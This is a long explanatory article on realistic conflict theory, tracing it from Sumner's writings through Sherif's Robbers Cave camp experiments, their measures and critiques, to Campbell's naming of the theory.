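# Competition for Scarce Resources and Hostility Between Groups: Realistic Conflict Theory from Robbers Cave to Its Reexaminations

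## The idea that scarcity makes enemies, 1906 to 1949

According to realistic conflict theory, groups become hostile to one another when they compete, or believe they compete, for something that only one can have. For example, two youth football clubs might both want the only pitch in town on Saturday mornings. In August, the parents at one club have no opinion about the parents at the other. By November, one club has the pitch, the other trains in a car park, and parents on each side tell stories about how badly the other side behaves.

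Realistic conflict theory is a theory in social psychology, best known through the summer camps for boys that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran in the United States between 1949 and 1954. The psychologist Donald Campbell named it later, but the argument is older than the camps. It is easy to state loosely because wanting the same goods, fighting over them and hating the rival so often occur together.

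### Two villages and one well

*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961), the report on the last of the camps, defines a group as a set of people who have more or less definite status and role relationships with one another and who share norms that regulate how members behave, at least in matters of consequence to the group. By this definition, a village with elders and a rule about who draws water first is a group, but strangers in a queue are not. A person's ingroup is a group they belong to, and an outgroup is one they do not belong to.

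Now suppose that two such villages share a well that gives 10,000 litres a day in the dry season, and each wants 6,000. Scarcity here means only that together they want more than the well gives. The contest over the day's water is zero-sum, because every litre one village draws is a litre the other goes without. Only the division of the water is zero-sum, since both villages lose if they wreck the pump in a brawl and both gain if they dig a second well.

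The villagers can compete without fighting. Some get up earlier, or the elders agree on 5,000 litres each, though everyone complains. They can even compete without meeting, if each village has its own borehole into the same groundwater. In *Conflict*, a chapter of their 1921 textbook, the sociologists Robert Park and Ernest Burgess wrote that conflict requires contact, while competition requires neither contact nor communication.

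Groups can also fight without hatred. Suppose the upper village posts guards, and they beat a man who comes for water. If they would gladly have left him alone in a wet year, the beating is instrumental harm, which people do as a means to a goal or cause as a side effect, and which doesn't require hostility. The side effects can be worse than the beatings, since the upper village might drill deeper and dry out every garden in the lower village without thinking about the people there.

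Enmity is hostility toward a group as such, shown in dislike, insults, and harm beyond what is needed to gain the contested good. If young men from the lower village burn a barn uphill, they gain no water. A rough test is to imagine that the rains come and the well refills. Harm done only to get water should then stop, but enmity may well continue. Sherif and colleagues expected this, writing that once a group has settled on a stereotype of its neighbors, the stereotype passes into the language and can outlast the relations that produced it. Enmity can also have other sources, and two villages that never shared a well can hate each other over religion or an old murder.

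### Sumner's competition of life

William Graham Sumner, a professor of political and social science at Yale, gave the argument its best-known early form. Sumner, in *Folkways* (1906), pictured early human society as small groups scattered over a territory, with peace and order inside each "we-group" and, toward every "others-group," war and plunder except where agreements had softened it. Loyalty to insiders and contempt for outsiders were, he thought, "common products of the same situation." He called the resulting outlook ethnocentrism: one's own group is the center of everything, and one rates all others by reference to it. (The word was not his. Ludwig Gumplowicz, an earlier sociologist whose books Sumner cited, had used it in print by 1879, and had already traced conflicts between ethnic groups to their material interests.)

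Sumner's *War* (1911), an essay he wrote in 1903 that his editor published after his death, explains most plainly what the "situation" was and why it should produce hatred. Sumner distinguished the struggle for existence, in which a person wrests a living from nature, from the competition of life, in which people seek the same supplies. That competition is mild where supplies are large and people few, and violent where many people strive for a small supply. He argued that people live in groups because those who hunt and gather together do better than those who work alone. Each group must control some land, so the competition runs between groups. Members of a group share a single interest and regard every other group with suspicion, even in years when nobody fights. Because a group that quarrels internally will lose its battles, the outside threat also creates discipline and comradeship within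 the group.

Sumner himself drew a testable consequence from the argument, that wherever groups live without war, either they are not crowded or long fighting has already ended in treaties. Australian groups did not go to war, he wrote, because none of them owned anything worth pillaging. He also cited the missionary David Livingstone, who had reported that in the interior of southern Africa, away from the slave trade, people seldom fought except over cattle, and that some tribes refused to keep cattle so as not to tempt their neighbors.

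These are second-hand reports from missionaries, colonial officials and travelers, many of whom despised the people they described, and Sumner chose which ones to print. They also fit his theory less well than he supposed. He cited the scattered "Eskimo" as people without crowding and therefore without war, yet he also listed the Inuit of Greenland among his examples of ethnocentrism, because they believed that Europeans had come there to learn virtue and good manners. If both claims are right, a people can think itself superior to everyone else without any contest over supplies, and pride in one's own group and war with others do not arise from the same situation.

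Sumner also knew that scarcity can push people together. He noted that where one group's territory held salt, stone, water or fuel that its neighbors lacked, treaties of trade and marriage grew up, creating a middle state between war and peace. In *Folkways* he called the general pattern "antagonistic coöperation." By one traveler's account, the townspeople and nomads of the Sahara were enemies by caste and race, but they kept settling their quarrels because the nomads needed shelter and the townspeople needed transport. Sumner held that rivals combine when they can get more from nature together than the total they could get separately. For example, two villages that could each dig a shallow well giving 1,000 litres, or together a deep one giving 5,000, have reason to tolerate each other. Whether neighbors fight therefore depends on what they could gain by working together as well as on scarcity,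 and on this point Sumner was closer to Sherif's later work than his famous passages about hatred suggest.

Later psychologists argued with Sumner's famous passages. The social psychologist Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, took Sumner to imply that without scarcity and real conflict we should expect people to be neither strongly attached to their own group nor hostile toward others. Brewer thinks this is wrong, and that attachment comes first and does not depend on having an enemy.

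### Instinct, frustration and the prejudiced mind

By the time Sherif started planning his camps, psychologists mostly looked for the causes of group hatred inside the individual. One tradition attributed it to human nature. In 1932 Albert Einstein, at the invitation of the League of Nations, asked Sigmund Freud whether anything could free humanity from war. In Einstein and Freud's *Why War?* (1933), Einstein guesses that rulers can whip up a population so easily because people carry in them "a lust for hatred and destruction." Freud entirely agreed. He divided human instincts into those that conserve and unify and those that destroy and kill. His reply starts from the observation that people settle conflicts of interest, in principle, by violence, but he thought killing an enemy also satisfied a craving. A quarrel over property, in his view, gave people an occasion to act on a desire they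 already had. The psychologist William McDougall had similarly included pugnacity in his list of human instincts.

In *Motivation and Intergroup Aggression* (1970), Muzafer Sherif and his wife and collaborator, Carolyn Wood Sherif, called it circular to argue that people make wars because they are aggressive by nature, and then to cite those wars as proof of that nature. They also cited a survey of American soldiers in the Second World War, in which most said that they fought to get the job done or to avoid letting their outfits down, and only 2 percent named anger, revenge or fighting spirit. Soldiers may not report their motives accurately, and a man can hate the enemy without fighting for that reason. Still, the survey is a fair illustration of how much harm people can do without much enmity.

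A second explanation came from Yale, where in 1939 John Dollard, Neal Miller and three colleagues proposed that aggression always presupposes frustration and that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. Two years later Miller, Sears and colleagues (1941), in *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis*, withdrew the second claim as misleading. On the revised view, frustration produces impulses to several kinds of response, one of which is aggression. A frustrated person first acts on the strongest impulse, such as trying again or giving up. If that doesn't relieve the frustration, that impulse weakens and the next strongest takes over, so aggression becomes more likely the longer the frustration lasts.

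The Sherifs did not deny that frustrated people lash out, but they argued that private frustration cannot explain the choice of target. If the most frustrated people hated most, prejudice would run mainly from the downtrodden toward the powerful, but it very often runs the other way. They borrowed a comparison from the psychologist Otto Klineberg, who pointed out in 1950 that white Brazilians were on the whole much poorer than white Americans, yet Brazil had no lynchings of Black people. Whether a poor white man joined a lynch mob depended on whether his community allowed lynching. That argument counts against frustration as a complete theory of group hatred, but not against the narrower claim that frustration can make people aggressive. Leonard Berkowitz, reviewing fifty years of experiments in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), concluded that people can develop aggressive inclinations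 when something blocks them from a goal they expected to reach.

The remaining rival theory attributed prejudice to a type of person. Its most famous statement, *The Authoritarian Personality* by Theodor Adorno and colleagues, appeared in 1950, just after the first camp, but the idea that bigots are damaged people was already common. Sherif answered that a person's history affects where they fall on the group's scale of attitudes but does not set the scale. An unhappy childhood might make someone the worst bigot in town, or its one dissenter, but it doesn't explain why the whole town looks down on the same people.

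### From Smyrna to a summer camp

Sherif saw group hatred at close range while growing up in Ödemiş, a small town near Smyrna (now Izmir) in the Ottoman Empire. *The unknown Muzafer Sherif* (Kayaoğlu, Batur and Aslıtürk, 2014) counts eleven years of war and ethnic conflict in his life by the age of 17. In 1915 the authorities deported some 1,500 Armenians from Ödemiş alone, and in May 1919 Greek troops occupied Smyrna. *A Week With The Boys*, a 2012 magazine article reprinted by The Pickup (2026), reports that the teenage Sherif watched a soldier run a man through with a bayonet, ready the weapon again, look at Sherif, and walk away. Sherif seldom discussed those years, but when he did, he described great compassion and self-sacrifice within groups and "bestial destructiveness" toward outsiders, a pairing close to Sumner's. The article's claim that the bayonet attack led to his camp studies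 is an interpretation, but Sherif's phrase lends it some support.

As a student in Istanbul, Sherif was drawn to McDougall and translated one of his books. At Harvard and Columbia he turned from explaining behavior by inborn purpose to studying how other people shape what a person sees. In the work that became *The Psychology of Social Norms* (1936), he showed people a still point of light, which seems to move in a dark room, and asked how far it had moved. People who judged together gradually converged on a common answer. If a group could form a shared standard for something as private as perception, it could presumably form one for how to regard outsiders.

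Sherif seems to have come to a Marxist view of society during his doctoral years in the United States. Back in Turkey he was in contact with the country's Communist Party, wrote against racism, and attacked officials who sympathized with the Nazis. The authorities detained him for four weeks in 1944, and he left for the United States early the next year. Kayaoğlu and colleagues write that his politics and his psychology shared the conviction that antagonism between people reflects how a society is organized, and that people can organize it differently. So when he wrote to his former adviser Gardner Murphy in 1948, he already planned to study how to end conflict as well as how it begins. According to Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, the letter proposed setting two groups of boys in competition at a summer camp, using ordinary camp activities, and then looking for the best way to restore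 peace. A Rockefeller fellowship at Yale, home of the frustration-aggression group, let him start. He hoped the camp would work as a small model of relations between nations, so he came to the experiment wanting a particular result.

### What Sherif claimed

Readers often take Sherif for an economic determinist, someone who thinks that groups fight over money and land and that everything else is decoration. He said otherwise. The second chapter of the 1961 report is an outline that the team circulated before the 1954 camp, and in it Sherif and colleagues reject six theories that make one factor the sole or primary cause of relations between groups:

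- the inherent superiority or inferiority of some peoples
- national character
- innate instincts of aggression
- individual frustration
- direct economic gain
- the character of leaders

They entirely rejected inherent superiority and aggressive instinct as explanations. Each of the other factors, including economic gain, might matter most in some circumstances. In settled times, for instance, inherited prejudice would regulate how groups treat each other, but in a crisis another factor would become more important.

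Sherif and Sherif replaced the single cause with the "functional relations" between groups, roughly, what each group's pursuit of its goals does to the other's. The goals need not be material. A tournament with one prize is enough, and an organizer can easily create that kind of scarcity. Sherif was also unconvinced that material want drives human violence. Sherif and Sherif observed that the most violent acts seem to come from people with more food and more space. This view differs from that of Sumner, who saw hunger and crowding as the main causes.

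The outline still makes the strong prediction that boys who had barely met would develop "negative attitudes verging on enmity" toward a group they perceived to be in the way of their shared goals, and that such attitudes arise "whenever" an outgroup looks like an obstacle. Despite the word "whenever," this is compatible with the warnings against single causes, because something can be enough to cause hostility without being its only cause. The theory can therefore be divided into four claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

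1. Competition is enough to produce enmity. Put ordinary people with no shared history into two groups and a contest that only one group can win, and hostility follows. Sherif and Sherif called conflict between the goals of groups "the sufficient condition" for aggressive tendencies. Groups that compete hard and stay on good terms would count against it.

2. Enmity needs competition. Where two groups have nothing to contest, no hostility should arise between them. Sumner's account implies this; Sherif's rejection of single causes sits badly with it. A counterexample has to show real enmity. People who merely treat their own group better (ingroup favoritism) may wish the other group no harm.

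3. Perceived competition works like real competition. Sherif and colleagues wrote of an outgroup "perceived" as an obstacle, and Brewer describes the relevant threat as "actual or imagined." The claim cuts both ways. Villagers who wrongly believe that their neighbors are draining the well should come to hate them, and villagers whose neighbors really are draining it, unnoticed, should not.

4. Shared goals undo the enmity. Sherif's name for the remedy was the superordinate goal, one that both groups want and neither can reach alone, such as repairing a pump that takes the labor of both villages. He predicted that merely bringing hostile groups together would do little, and that a series of such goals would wear the hostility down. Enmity that survives the joint work would count against him, and so would enmity that fades during it for some other reason.

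## The camps of 1949 and 1954 as Sherif reported them

Sherif designed his camps to test two of these claims, that competition is enough to make strangers hostile to each other and that shared goals can reconcile them. For decades readers knew the camps only from what he and his colleagues published, but our understanding of them has changed since researchers read the staff's notes. In an interview for The Art of Manliness' *Robbers Cave Experiment*, the writer Gina Perry, who traced some of the former campers, describes staff goading the boys into greater conflict. The published account is still worth following closely because the theory's reputation rests on it and because Sherif and his colleagues openly described a good deal of staging.

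### A first attempt in Connecticut

The first camp took place in 1949 at Happy Valley Camp in Winsted, Connecticut, with 24 boys of about twelve from lower-middle-class Protestant families. For the first days the boys mixed freely while staff watched who made friends with whom. Staff then divided them into two groups of twelve, deliberately splitting up the new friends. Bazar records that the groups called themselves the Red Devils and the Bulldogs.

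This precaution mattered because, if the boys had formed teams with their friends, nobody could have said whether their later loyalty came from belonging to a team or from liking the people in it. According to Sherif and colleagues, once the groups had lived, worked and played separately for a while, the boys' preferences shifted from their first friends toward their new groups. Staff then had the groups compete and put them in situations where each got in the other's way. The boys began calling their opponents "bums" and "cheaters," and some fought.

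After the main experiment, staff tried to break up the two groups and get everyone to mix, but the boys resisted. Sherif reported in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) that giving both groups a common enemy did help. He called this an expedient and did not use it again, because uniting some groups against others sets up a larger conflict. The result was awkward for Sherif, who hoped to learn about peace between nations, because the remedy relied on the same kind of rivalry that had caused the hostility.

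A second camp, in 1953, ended early after the boys blamed the friction on the camp's management. The plan for the 1954 camp therefore required that whatever frustrated the boys look like the other group's doing, and that the boys be unable to discover the staff's part in it by comparing accounts. Sherif drew the conclusions of his 1958 article from only the 1949 and 1954 camps.

### Twenty-two ordinary boys

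The third camp was in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. According to The Pickup's *Let's Remember the Time OU Psychologists Turned Robbers Cave State Park*, visitors with impressive credentials went to two dozen public schools in Oklahoma City, watched the fifth graders at recess and went through their school records. They wanted white, Protestant, middle-class boys with similar IQ scores. Sherif reported that the boys did well at school and got on with other children, and that none came from a broken home or knew any of the others.

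Each requirement ruled out a rival explanation. The boys shared a religion and a class, so they could not fall out over either, and they had never met, so they had no earlier quarrels to continue. Because they were happy at home and popular at school, they had little frustration to take out on strangers, which was Sherif's answer in advance to anyone who blamed hostility on private frustration. These requirements also made the sample very narrow. Sherif and colleagues conceded that eleven-year-olds are not adults, that quarrels at a summer camp are not the grim and lasting problems of adult groups, and that the boys had brought their own society's customs with them.

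Twenty-two boys came, eleven to a group. The plan called for a small fee, $25 at most, which gave the staff grounds to ask parents not to visit. As far as the boys knew, this was an ordinary camp, but one of the senior counselors in each group was an observer. He spent at least twelve hours a day with the boys, never wrote in front of them, and finished the day's notes after they had gone to sleep. Staff also took 1,200 photographs, after making a show of photographing everything in sight, and recorded some conversations with a hidden machine.

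### "Our" diamond

One group arrived on June 19 and the other on June 20. For about a week, staff kept them from meeting and gave each group activities that required its members to cooperate. The boys carried a canoe overland to a swimming hole and cooked from bulk ingredients, and one group put up a large tent as a storm approached. Each group received $10 from a treasure hunt and had to agree on how to spend it. Both bought baseball equipment.

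By the end of the week each group had a leader, a name and customs. The Rattlers followed Mills, one of the smallest boys in the group, who was a good organizer and something of a clown. (The published account uses invented names for all the boys.) They cursed a lot and didn't cry over injuries. The Eagles followed Craig, discouraged cursing, cried when they were hurt, and swam naked. Two Eagles became so homesick that staff quietly sent them home at the end of the week, leaving nine.

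The boys' behavior before anybody offered them a prize bears directly on the theory. On their sixth day some Rattlers found paper cups at their swimming hole and resented the "outsiders" they assumed had left them, although the cups were probably their own. The next evening they heard strangers playing on the ball field, and their first reaction was to "run them off" and challenge them. The day after that they announced that the field was "our diamond," and one boy warned that the others had better not be in "our" swimming hole. When staff told them that another group was in camp and wanted to challenge them, the Rattlers insisted on challenging first.

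The Eagles took longer to show interest in the other group. Staff told them about it three days before the end of the week, and Sherif and colleagues report that the boys made no comment. A day later one of them mentioned seeing a strange boy across the grounds, and again nobody showed interest. But when they heard the Rattlers at play from the ball field, a boy called Wilson used a racial slur for them, another asked whether the Eagles could play them, and Craig told the staff to issue a challenge. The Eagles felt they needed a name only after this.

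Some of the boys had asked on the bus to camp about playing baseball against strangers, which is not hostility, but wanting to run strangers off a field comes closer. The Rattlers had found the field only two days before, and nobody had ever kept them from using it. A defender of Sherif can still say that they saw a competitor and reacted as the theory predicts, because the camp had one good diamond and two groups who wanted it. But perhaps forming a tight group for a week is enough to make its members possessive and suspicious of outsiders. In later experiments, psychologists found that people favor their own group even without competition. Sherif and colleagues attributed the boys' eagerness to compete to their upbringing. That may be right, but if so, the tournament built on an eagerness the boys already had.

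### A tournament with a chosen winner

The staff then arranged the contests the boys had asked for. The groups would collect points over four days, and the group with more points would win a trophy, along with a medal and a four-bladed knife for each member. The staff laid the prizes out in the mess hall, and Sherif and colleagues say the boys were fascinated by them.

The boys could see for themselves who had won ten of the fifteen events: three baseball games, three tugs-of-war, three tent-pitching contests and a game of touch football. Staff judged the other five, which were three cabin inspections, an evening of skits and songs, and a treasure hunt that each group ran in its own part of the camp. Sherif and colleagues explain that they included the judged events so that they could "juggle points" and keep both sides hoping to win. They adjusted the scores in favor of the Eagles, who had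 lost the first baseball game and the first tug-of-war. At meals, with both groups present, staff ceremoniously raised the scores on a pair of drawn thermometers.

Staff also picked the winner. The scores were so close by the last afternoon that the treasure hunt would decide the result, and the experimenters had plotted the two routes so that the Eagles would finish first. They announced times of 8 minutes 38 seconds for the Eagles and 10 minutes 15 seconds for the Rattlers. The experimenters favored the Eagles because the group was down to nine boys, its best athlete had talked of going home, and if it fell apart after a defeat, there would be no second group to reconcile with the Rattlers.

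The contest was still real to the boys, and several cried over it, but Sherif was testing a particular sort of competition, in which each side believes until the last hour that it can win. The closeness of the contest seems to have mattered. Sherif and colleagues noticed that the boys took some defeats calmly, either because they had expected to lose that event or because they thought they could still win the tournament without it. A one-sided tournament might have left the weaker group bored or resigned.

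### Burned flags and stolen knives

On the day before the first game, an Eagle called Myers suggested that they might make friends with the other boys, so that nobody would hold a grudge. The groups saw each other for the first time the next day, and Myers started the name-calling. The Rattlers sang insulting songs throughout the game. Two Rattlers who were not playing shouted as loudly as anyone, though one had arrived late and had not seen how the quarrel began. The Rattlers won and still gave three cheers for the losers.

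That evening the Eagles lost the first tug-of-war. On the way to their cabin they noticed the Rattlers' flag on the ball field, set fire to it, and hung the scorched remnant back up. The next morning staff had the Rattlers finish breakfast first, so that they would reach the field before the Eagles and find the flag. Sherif and colleagues had planned to invent situations in which each group frustrated the other, and they wrote that the burned flag made this unnecessary. From then on they only had to time the groups' comings and goings.

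The Rattlers agreed that one of them would ask the Eagles whether they had burned the flag, and would start a fight if they said yes. The Eagles said yes. Martin, a mild boy who had earlier spoken up for sportsmanship, seized the Eagles' flag and ran off with it, and he and some others burned it. Fistfights broke out, and staff had to stop them. In the second tug-of-war, later that day, the Eagles sat down and dug in their heels, which the Rattlers thought unfair. At 10:30 that night the Rattlers blackened their faces and raided the Eagles' cabin. They turned over beds, ripped the mosquito netting and took a pair of jeans belonging to Mason, the athlete who had by then replaced Craig as the Eagles' leader. Mills painted "The Last of the Eagles" on the legs and used the jeans as a flag.

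The Eagles wanted to strike back the same night, but staff stopped them when somebody mentioned rocks. Armed with sticks and bats, they wrecked the Rattlers' cabin the next morning, then went home and filled socks with stones in case the Rattlers came back. After the final result, the Eagles went to jump in the creek, and while they were gone the Rattlers raided again and took the knives and medals. The Rattlers offered to return them if the Eagles crawled on their bellies. Fights broke out, and the Rattlers' counselors had to force their boys back up the trail one at a time.

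Some of this was plainly enmity, since burning a flag earned no points. The last raid is the clearest case, because the Rattlers already held the prizes and offered to give them up if the Eagles would crawl. The hostility also outlasted the contest. Staff kept the groups apart all the next day, except when they led the Rattlers past the Eagles' cabin on an evening hike. The Rattlers shouted insults on the way, and the following morning the Eagles found another of their flags burned and floating in the water.

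It is harder to say what produced the enmity. The two groups attacked each other five times during the tournament or straight after it. Three of the attacks followed a defeat or, in the tug-of-war, a near-defeat, and the other two were reprisals. A frustration theorist could say that the losers attacked out of frustration, and Sherif and colleagues observed that a beaten group tended to quarrel internally until a joint attack on the other side restored its spirits. One could also say that after the first flag was burned the boys were retaliating and would have continued without any trophy. Sherif could fairly reply that competition consists of losing and retaliating. But his hypothesis for this stage of the camp combined "competition and frustrating relations", and the camp did not test them separately. Two groups might behave differently if they competed hard but nobody arranged for them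 to find the insults.

The boys also held back more than the list of raids suggests. For the first two days they cheered their opponents after each game. They talked about many more raids than they carried out, and neither group attacked unless its leader agreed. Adults were always near enough to step in, and Sherif and colleagues thought that knowing this made the boys somewhat braver.

### Counting the hostility

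Staff waited until the second day after the tournament to begin measuring what the boys thought of each other, so that they would not record a passing mood.

Each boy told his counselor in private which boys in the whole camp were his friends. The Rattlers gave 6.4 percent of their choices to Eagles, and the Eagles gave 7.5 percent of theirs to Rattlers, or five choices on each side. These low figures are weak evidence of hostility, because the boys had lived with their own group for two weeks and had met the others only as opponents. Few would have had friends on the other side even if everyone had been polite. Their answers about whom they disliked are stronger evidence, since they could also have named boys in their own group. Three quarters of the Rattlers' dislikes were of Eagles, and 95 percent of the Eagles' dislikes were of Rattlers.

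The boys also rated both groups on six words they already used, three favorable ("brave," "tough" and "friendly") and three unfavorable ("sneaky," "smart alecs" and "stinkers"). For each word, a boy wrote down whether it fitted all, most, some, a few or none of the group. Sherif and colleagues counted 53 percent of the Rattlers' ratings of the Eagles as unfavorable, and 76.9 percent of the Eagles' ratings of the Rattlers. All of the Rattlers' ratings of themselves were favorable, as were about 94 percent of the Eagles'. The Eagles thought worse of the Rattlers than the Rattlers thought of them, even though the Eagles had won the tournament. If hostility came mainly from losing, the Rattlers should have given the harsher ratings. However, the Eagles had suffered the last raid, and many were afraid of the bigger boys on the other side.

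For a less direct measure, the staff ran a bean-picking contest. Both groups refused at first but agreed when they heard that the counselors had bet on the result and that the winners would get $5. Each boy had a minute to pick up beans from the grass one at a time and push them through a half-inch opening into a paper bag. Everyone then sat in a hall while the experimenter called out a name, that boy stood up, and a projector showed what he had supposedly collected. After five seconds the picture disappeared and all the boys wrote down how many beans they thought they had seen. The experimenter showed the same 35 beans every time, with a few moved around.

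On average, the Rattlers credited their own members with 3.4 beans too many and the Eagles with 0.3 too few. The Eagles credited their own members with 11.8 too many and the Rattlers with 4.6 too many. The test is neat because the boys did not know that their guesses revealed an attitude. However, it revealed only ingroup favoritism, and the Eagles overestimated the Rattlers too, though by less than they overestimated themselves. Nobody ran the test before the tournament, so it is impossible to say whether competition created the bias or the bias already existed.

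The last measure concerned the second tug-of-war. The Eagles had sat down at once, and the Rattlers pulled standing for about seven minutes before they sat down too. At the fortieth minute the staff announced that the contest would end in fifteen more, so both groups were sitting for 48 of its 55 minutes. The next morning the observers asked each boy how long the contest had lasted after both groups sat down. The Eagles, who had been slowly winning, gave a median estimate of 30 minutes. The Rattlers' median was an hour, and two of them said three and a half hours. Every Rattler's estimate was higher than every Eagle's.

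Sherif and colleagues read this as a sign of how differently the two groups experienced the same event. That seems right, but it is weak evidence of enmity, because time drags for anyone who is exhausted and about to lose. The Rattlers also could not separate the sitting part from the whole contest, and if they were estimating all 55 minutes, their typical answer was nearly correct.

### Seven meetings that changed nothing

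Many people who worked on race relations and international understanding in the 1950s recommended contact between groups, hoping that people who met would come to like each other. Sherif expected contact alone to fail, and he tested it before trying anything else. Staff brought the groups together seven times, for between fifteen minutes and about an hour, and left the boys to themselves each time.

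The groups first met to guess numbers of beans, and then to rate the two groups. Some of the Rattlers noticed that the pencils were of the "Eagle" brand and dropped them on the floor. The next meetings were supper, an evening with two short films about the sea, breakfast, setting off firecrackers together on the Fourth of July, and lunch. The groups sat apart every time. Whenever the Rattlers went through a door first, the Eagles said "Ladies first." Boys threw paper and leftovers at supper, and the last lunch turned into a fight with rolls and mashed potatoes that lasted about ten minutes, with a brief pause for cake and ice cream.

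The prediction held, and Sherif concluded that contact without shared goals was unlikely to bring any lasting reduction in hostility. The test was too short to support that conclusion. All seven meetings took place between one morning and lunchtime the next day, and the first came only two days after the last raid. Two of them were poor examples of pleasant contact, since one was the second half of a contest for money and in the other the boys had to say how many of their enemies were "stinkers". Robbers Cave showed only that a day and a half of unsupervised meals and films will not reconcile boys who are still furious. It's quite possible that a month of them would have done better.

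### A tap, a film and a truck

On the afternoon after the mashed potato fight, the camp's water ran out. Staff had closed the valve on the tank up the mountain, put two boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. So that nobody would blame the camp, they told the boys that vandals had tampered with the water in the past. They also said they needed about 25 people to find the fault, and all the boys volunteered. The boys searched in separate parties, each with a counselor, and met at the tank, hot and thirsty.

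There they found the tank nearly full, but nothing came out of the tap. For most of an hour, boys from both groups took turns working on it with their knives while the rest crowded round and gave advice. Eventually the staff finished the job with wrenches. The Rattlers let the Eagles, who had brought no canteens and were thirstier, drink first without complaint. While they waited, boys from the two groups caught lizards together and carved whistles. At supper that evening, the two groups threw food at each other again.

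Sherif and colleagues had not expected one shared task to be enough, so the next day staff offered to show the film *Treasure Island*, which they already had in camp. They said that it cost $15 and that the camp could not pay for all of it. After some haggling, each group agreed to contribute $3.50, or about 31 cents for each of the eleven Rattlers and 39 cents for each of the nine Eagles. Nobody minded the difference, which Sherif and colleagues took as a sign that the boys still thought of fairness in terms of groups. The boys sat mostly with their own group during the film.

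The main effort was an overnight trip to Cedar Lake, 60 miles away. The groups traveled in separate trucks. At midday, when everyone was hungry, the truck that was supposed to fetch the food failed to start, as the staff had planned. It faced uphill and was too heavy to push. The tug-of-war rope lay nearby, and Mills suggested a tug-of-war against the truck. On the first pull, most of the boys lined up with their own groups on two lengths of the rope. On the second, they were thoroughly mixed, the engine "started," and they cheered and slapped each other on the back.

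The next events best show how the method worked. The Eagles' leaders had just decided not to cook with the Rattlers, but the meat came in one uncut eight-pound can, and dividing it between the groups would have taken longer than slicing it. While the boys were still arguing, somebody began to cut, others began to mix the drinks, and the groups soon made lunch together without ever agreeing to. Later they found that each group's tent was missing parts that the other group had, and they exchanged them in a few words. The staff had made cooperation the easiest way to get lunch or a bed, so the boys did not need to like each other first, and the friendliness came afterwards.

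By the next day the boys were joking about the raids. When staff said that only one truck was fit for a trip to the Arkansas border, a Rattler objected to sharing it, but Mills persuaded both groups to ride together. On the way they took turns singing each group's favorite songs. On the last evening they put on skits for each other around a campfire, with no prompting from the staff. Most of them wanted to go home on one bus. When it stopped for refreshments, the Rattlers spent the $5 they had won in the bean contest on malted milks for everybody.

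Staff repeated the interviews and the ratings on the last day:

| | Rattlers, after the tournament | Rattlers, last day | Eagles, after the tournament | Eagles, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Dislikes that fell on the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavorable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

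The figure of 23.2 percent for the share of the Eagles' final friendship choices that went to Rattlers is doubtful, because the counts printed beside it, 41 for their own group and 15 for the Rattlers, give 26.8 percent. On either figure, the Eagles had warmed to the Rattlers less than the Rattlers had to them, and nearly half of their dislike choices were still Rattlers. Mason kept saying that he would rather the Eagles did things alone, though fewer of them listened to him. Group membership still mattered to the Rattlers too. Each Rattler had ten fellow Rattlers and nine Eagles to choose from, so about 47 percent of his choices should have gone to Eagles if the groups no longer mattered.

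Still, this is a large change in under a week, and it is the best evidence in the published account. But other things changed along with the goals. Staff ended the seven meetings on the second day of this last stage and ran the shared tasks from that afternoon until the sixth day, so the tasks had three times as long to work as the meetings and began after tempers had had more time to cool. The tournament was over. The lake was new to everybody, and both groups stood on the pier for a quarter of an hour discussing a poisonous snake in the water. Although Sherif had given up the common enemy on principle, the story about vandals gave the boys someone outside the camp to blame. Any of these might have helped. They probably don't explain all of the change, because the mixing so often began at the tap or the truck, but nobody can say how much was due to the goals.

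### No comparison group and no shortage

Sherif did not include a comparison pair of groups that shared a camp without competing. He could have brought two more groups to a similar park, kept them apart for a week in the same way, and then let them share the camp without a tournament, prizes or anyone timing their breakfasts. Friendly baseball games between them would have strongly supported the claim that competition causes hostility. If they had quarreled over the diamond and burned each other's flags anyway, the tournament would look more like an occasion for hostility than its cause. That outcome is plausible, because the Rattlers wanted to run the Eagles off a ball field before the two groups had met.

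A before-and-after comparison can partly make up for a missing control group, but that comparison exists only for the reconciliation, not for the hostility. Staff put off the questions about friends until after the tournament because they feared that asking three times in three weeks would make the boys suspicious. The evidence that competition turned neutral strangers into enemies therefore rests on observations by people who knew the hypothesis.

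The number of boys is also a problem. Sherif and colleagues ran significance tests as though each choice and rating were independent, but boys who share a cabin for three weeks influence one another's opinions, so for many purposes Robbers Cave is a study of two groups, observed once. Only one other Eagle had privately guessed that the long tug-of-war lasted as long as Mason's 45 minutes, but when the observer asked the whole group together the next morning, every Eagle agreed with Mason.

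The boys never went short of anything they needed. Each group had a cabin, a swimming hole and more than enough food. They fought over a trophy, and over sets of knives and medals that were scarce only because the staff had decided to give them to one side. This is compatible with Sherif's theory, but it isn't the situation Sumner described, in which neighboring groups were hungry. It isn't clear that the boys wanted the knives for their own sake. The day after the tournament some Rattlers asked whether the camp canteen sold knives, and Mills and others said that they didn't want the kind the Eagles had won.

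Water was the only necessity that ran short, and the boys responded by helping each other and letting the thirstiest drink first. The staff brought this about too, by arranging a shortage that would end for everyone at once when somebody cleared the tap, and they never made the two groups divide a limited supply of water.

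## The theory named and the camps repeated, 1951 to 1983

Donald Campbell named the theory in 1965, in an essay called "Ethnocentric and Other Altruistic Motives." The title calls ethnocentrism altruistic because Campbell thought that people serve their groups at their own expense, and that hostility toward outsiders often comes with that service. He was arguing with psychologists who explained behavior by individual pleasure and pain. They had trouble explaining war, since a man who guards the village well all night gets no more water than the neighbor who sleeps, and he may get killed.

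He called the theory "realistic" because it traces hostility to a real conflict, in which one group stands in the way of what the other wants. He meant the name to set it apart from explanations that Sherif had also opposed, in which people vent private troubles on a convenient target.

### From the camps to a list of propositions

Campbell also had a long anthropological tradition behind him, which van der Dennen reviews in *Of Badges, Bonds and Boundaries* (2000). In 1929 Maurice Davie gathered reports from around the world to support Sumner's picture of peace within the group and hatred toward outsiders, and in 1949 George Murdock called antagonism between groups the "inevitable concomitant" of solidarity within them. The tradition had at least one early dissenter, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson. In 1767 he made perhaps the first attempt to explain war from ethnographic reports,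 and he concluded that people fight more for honor than for booty.

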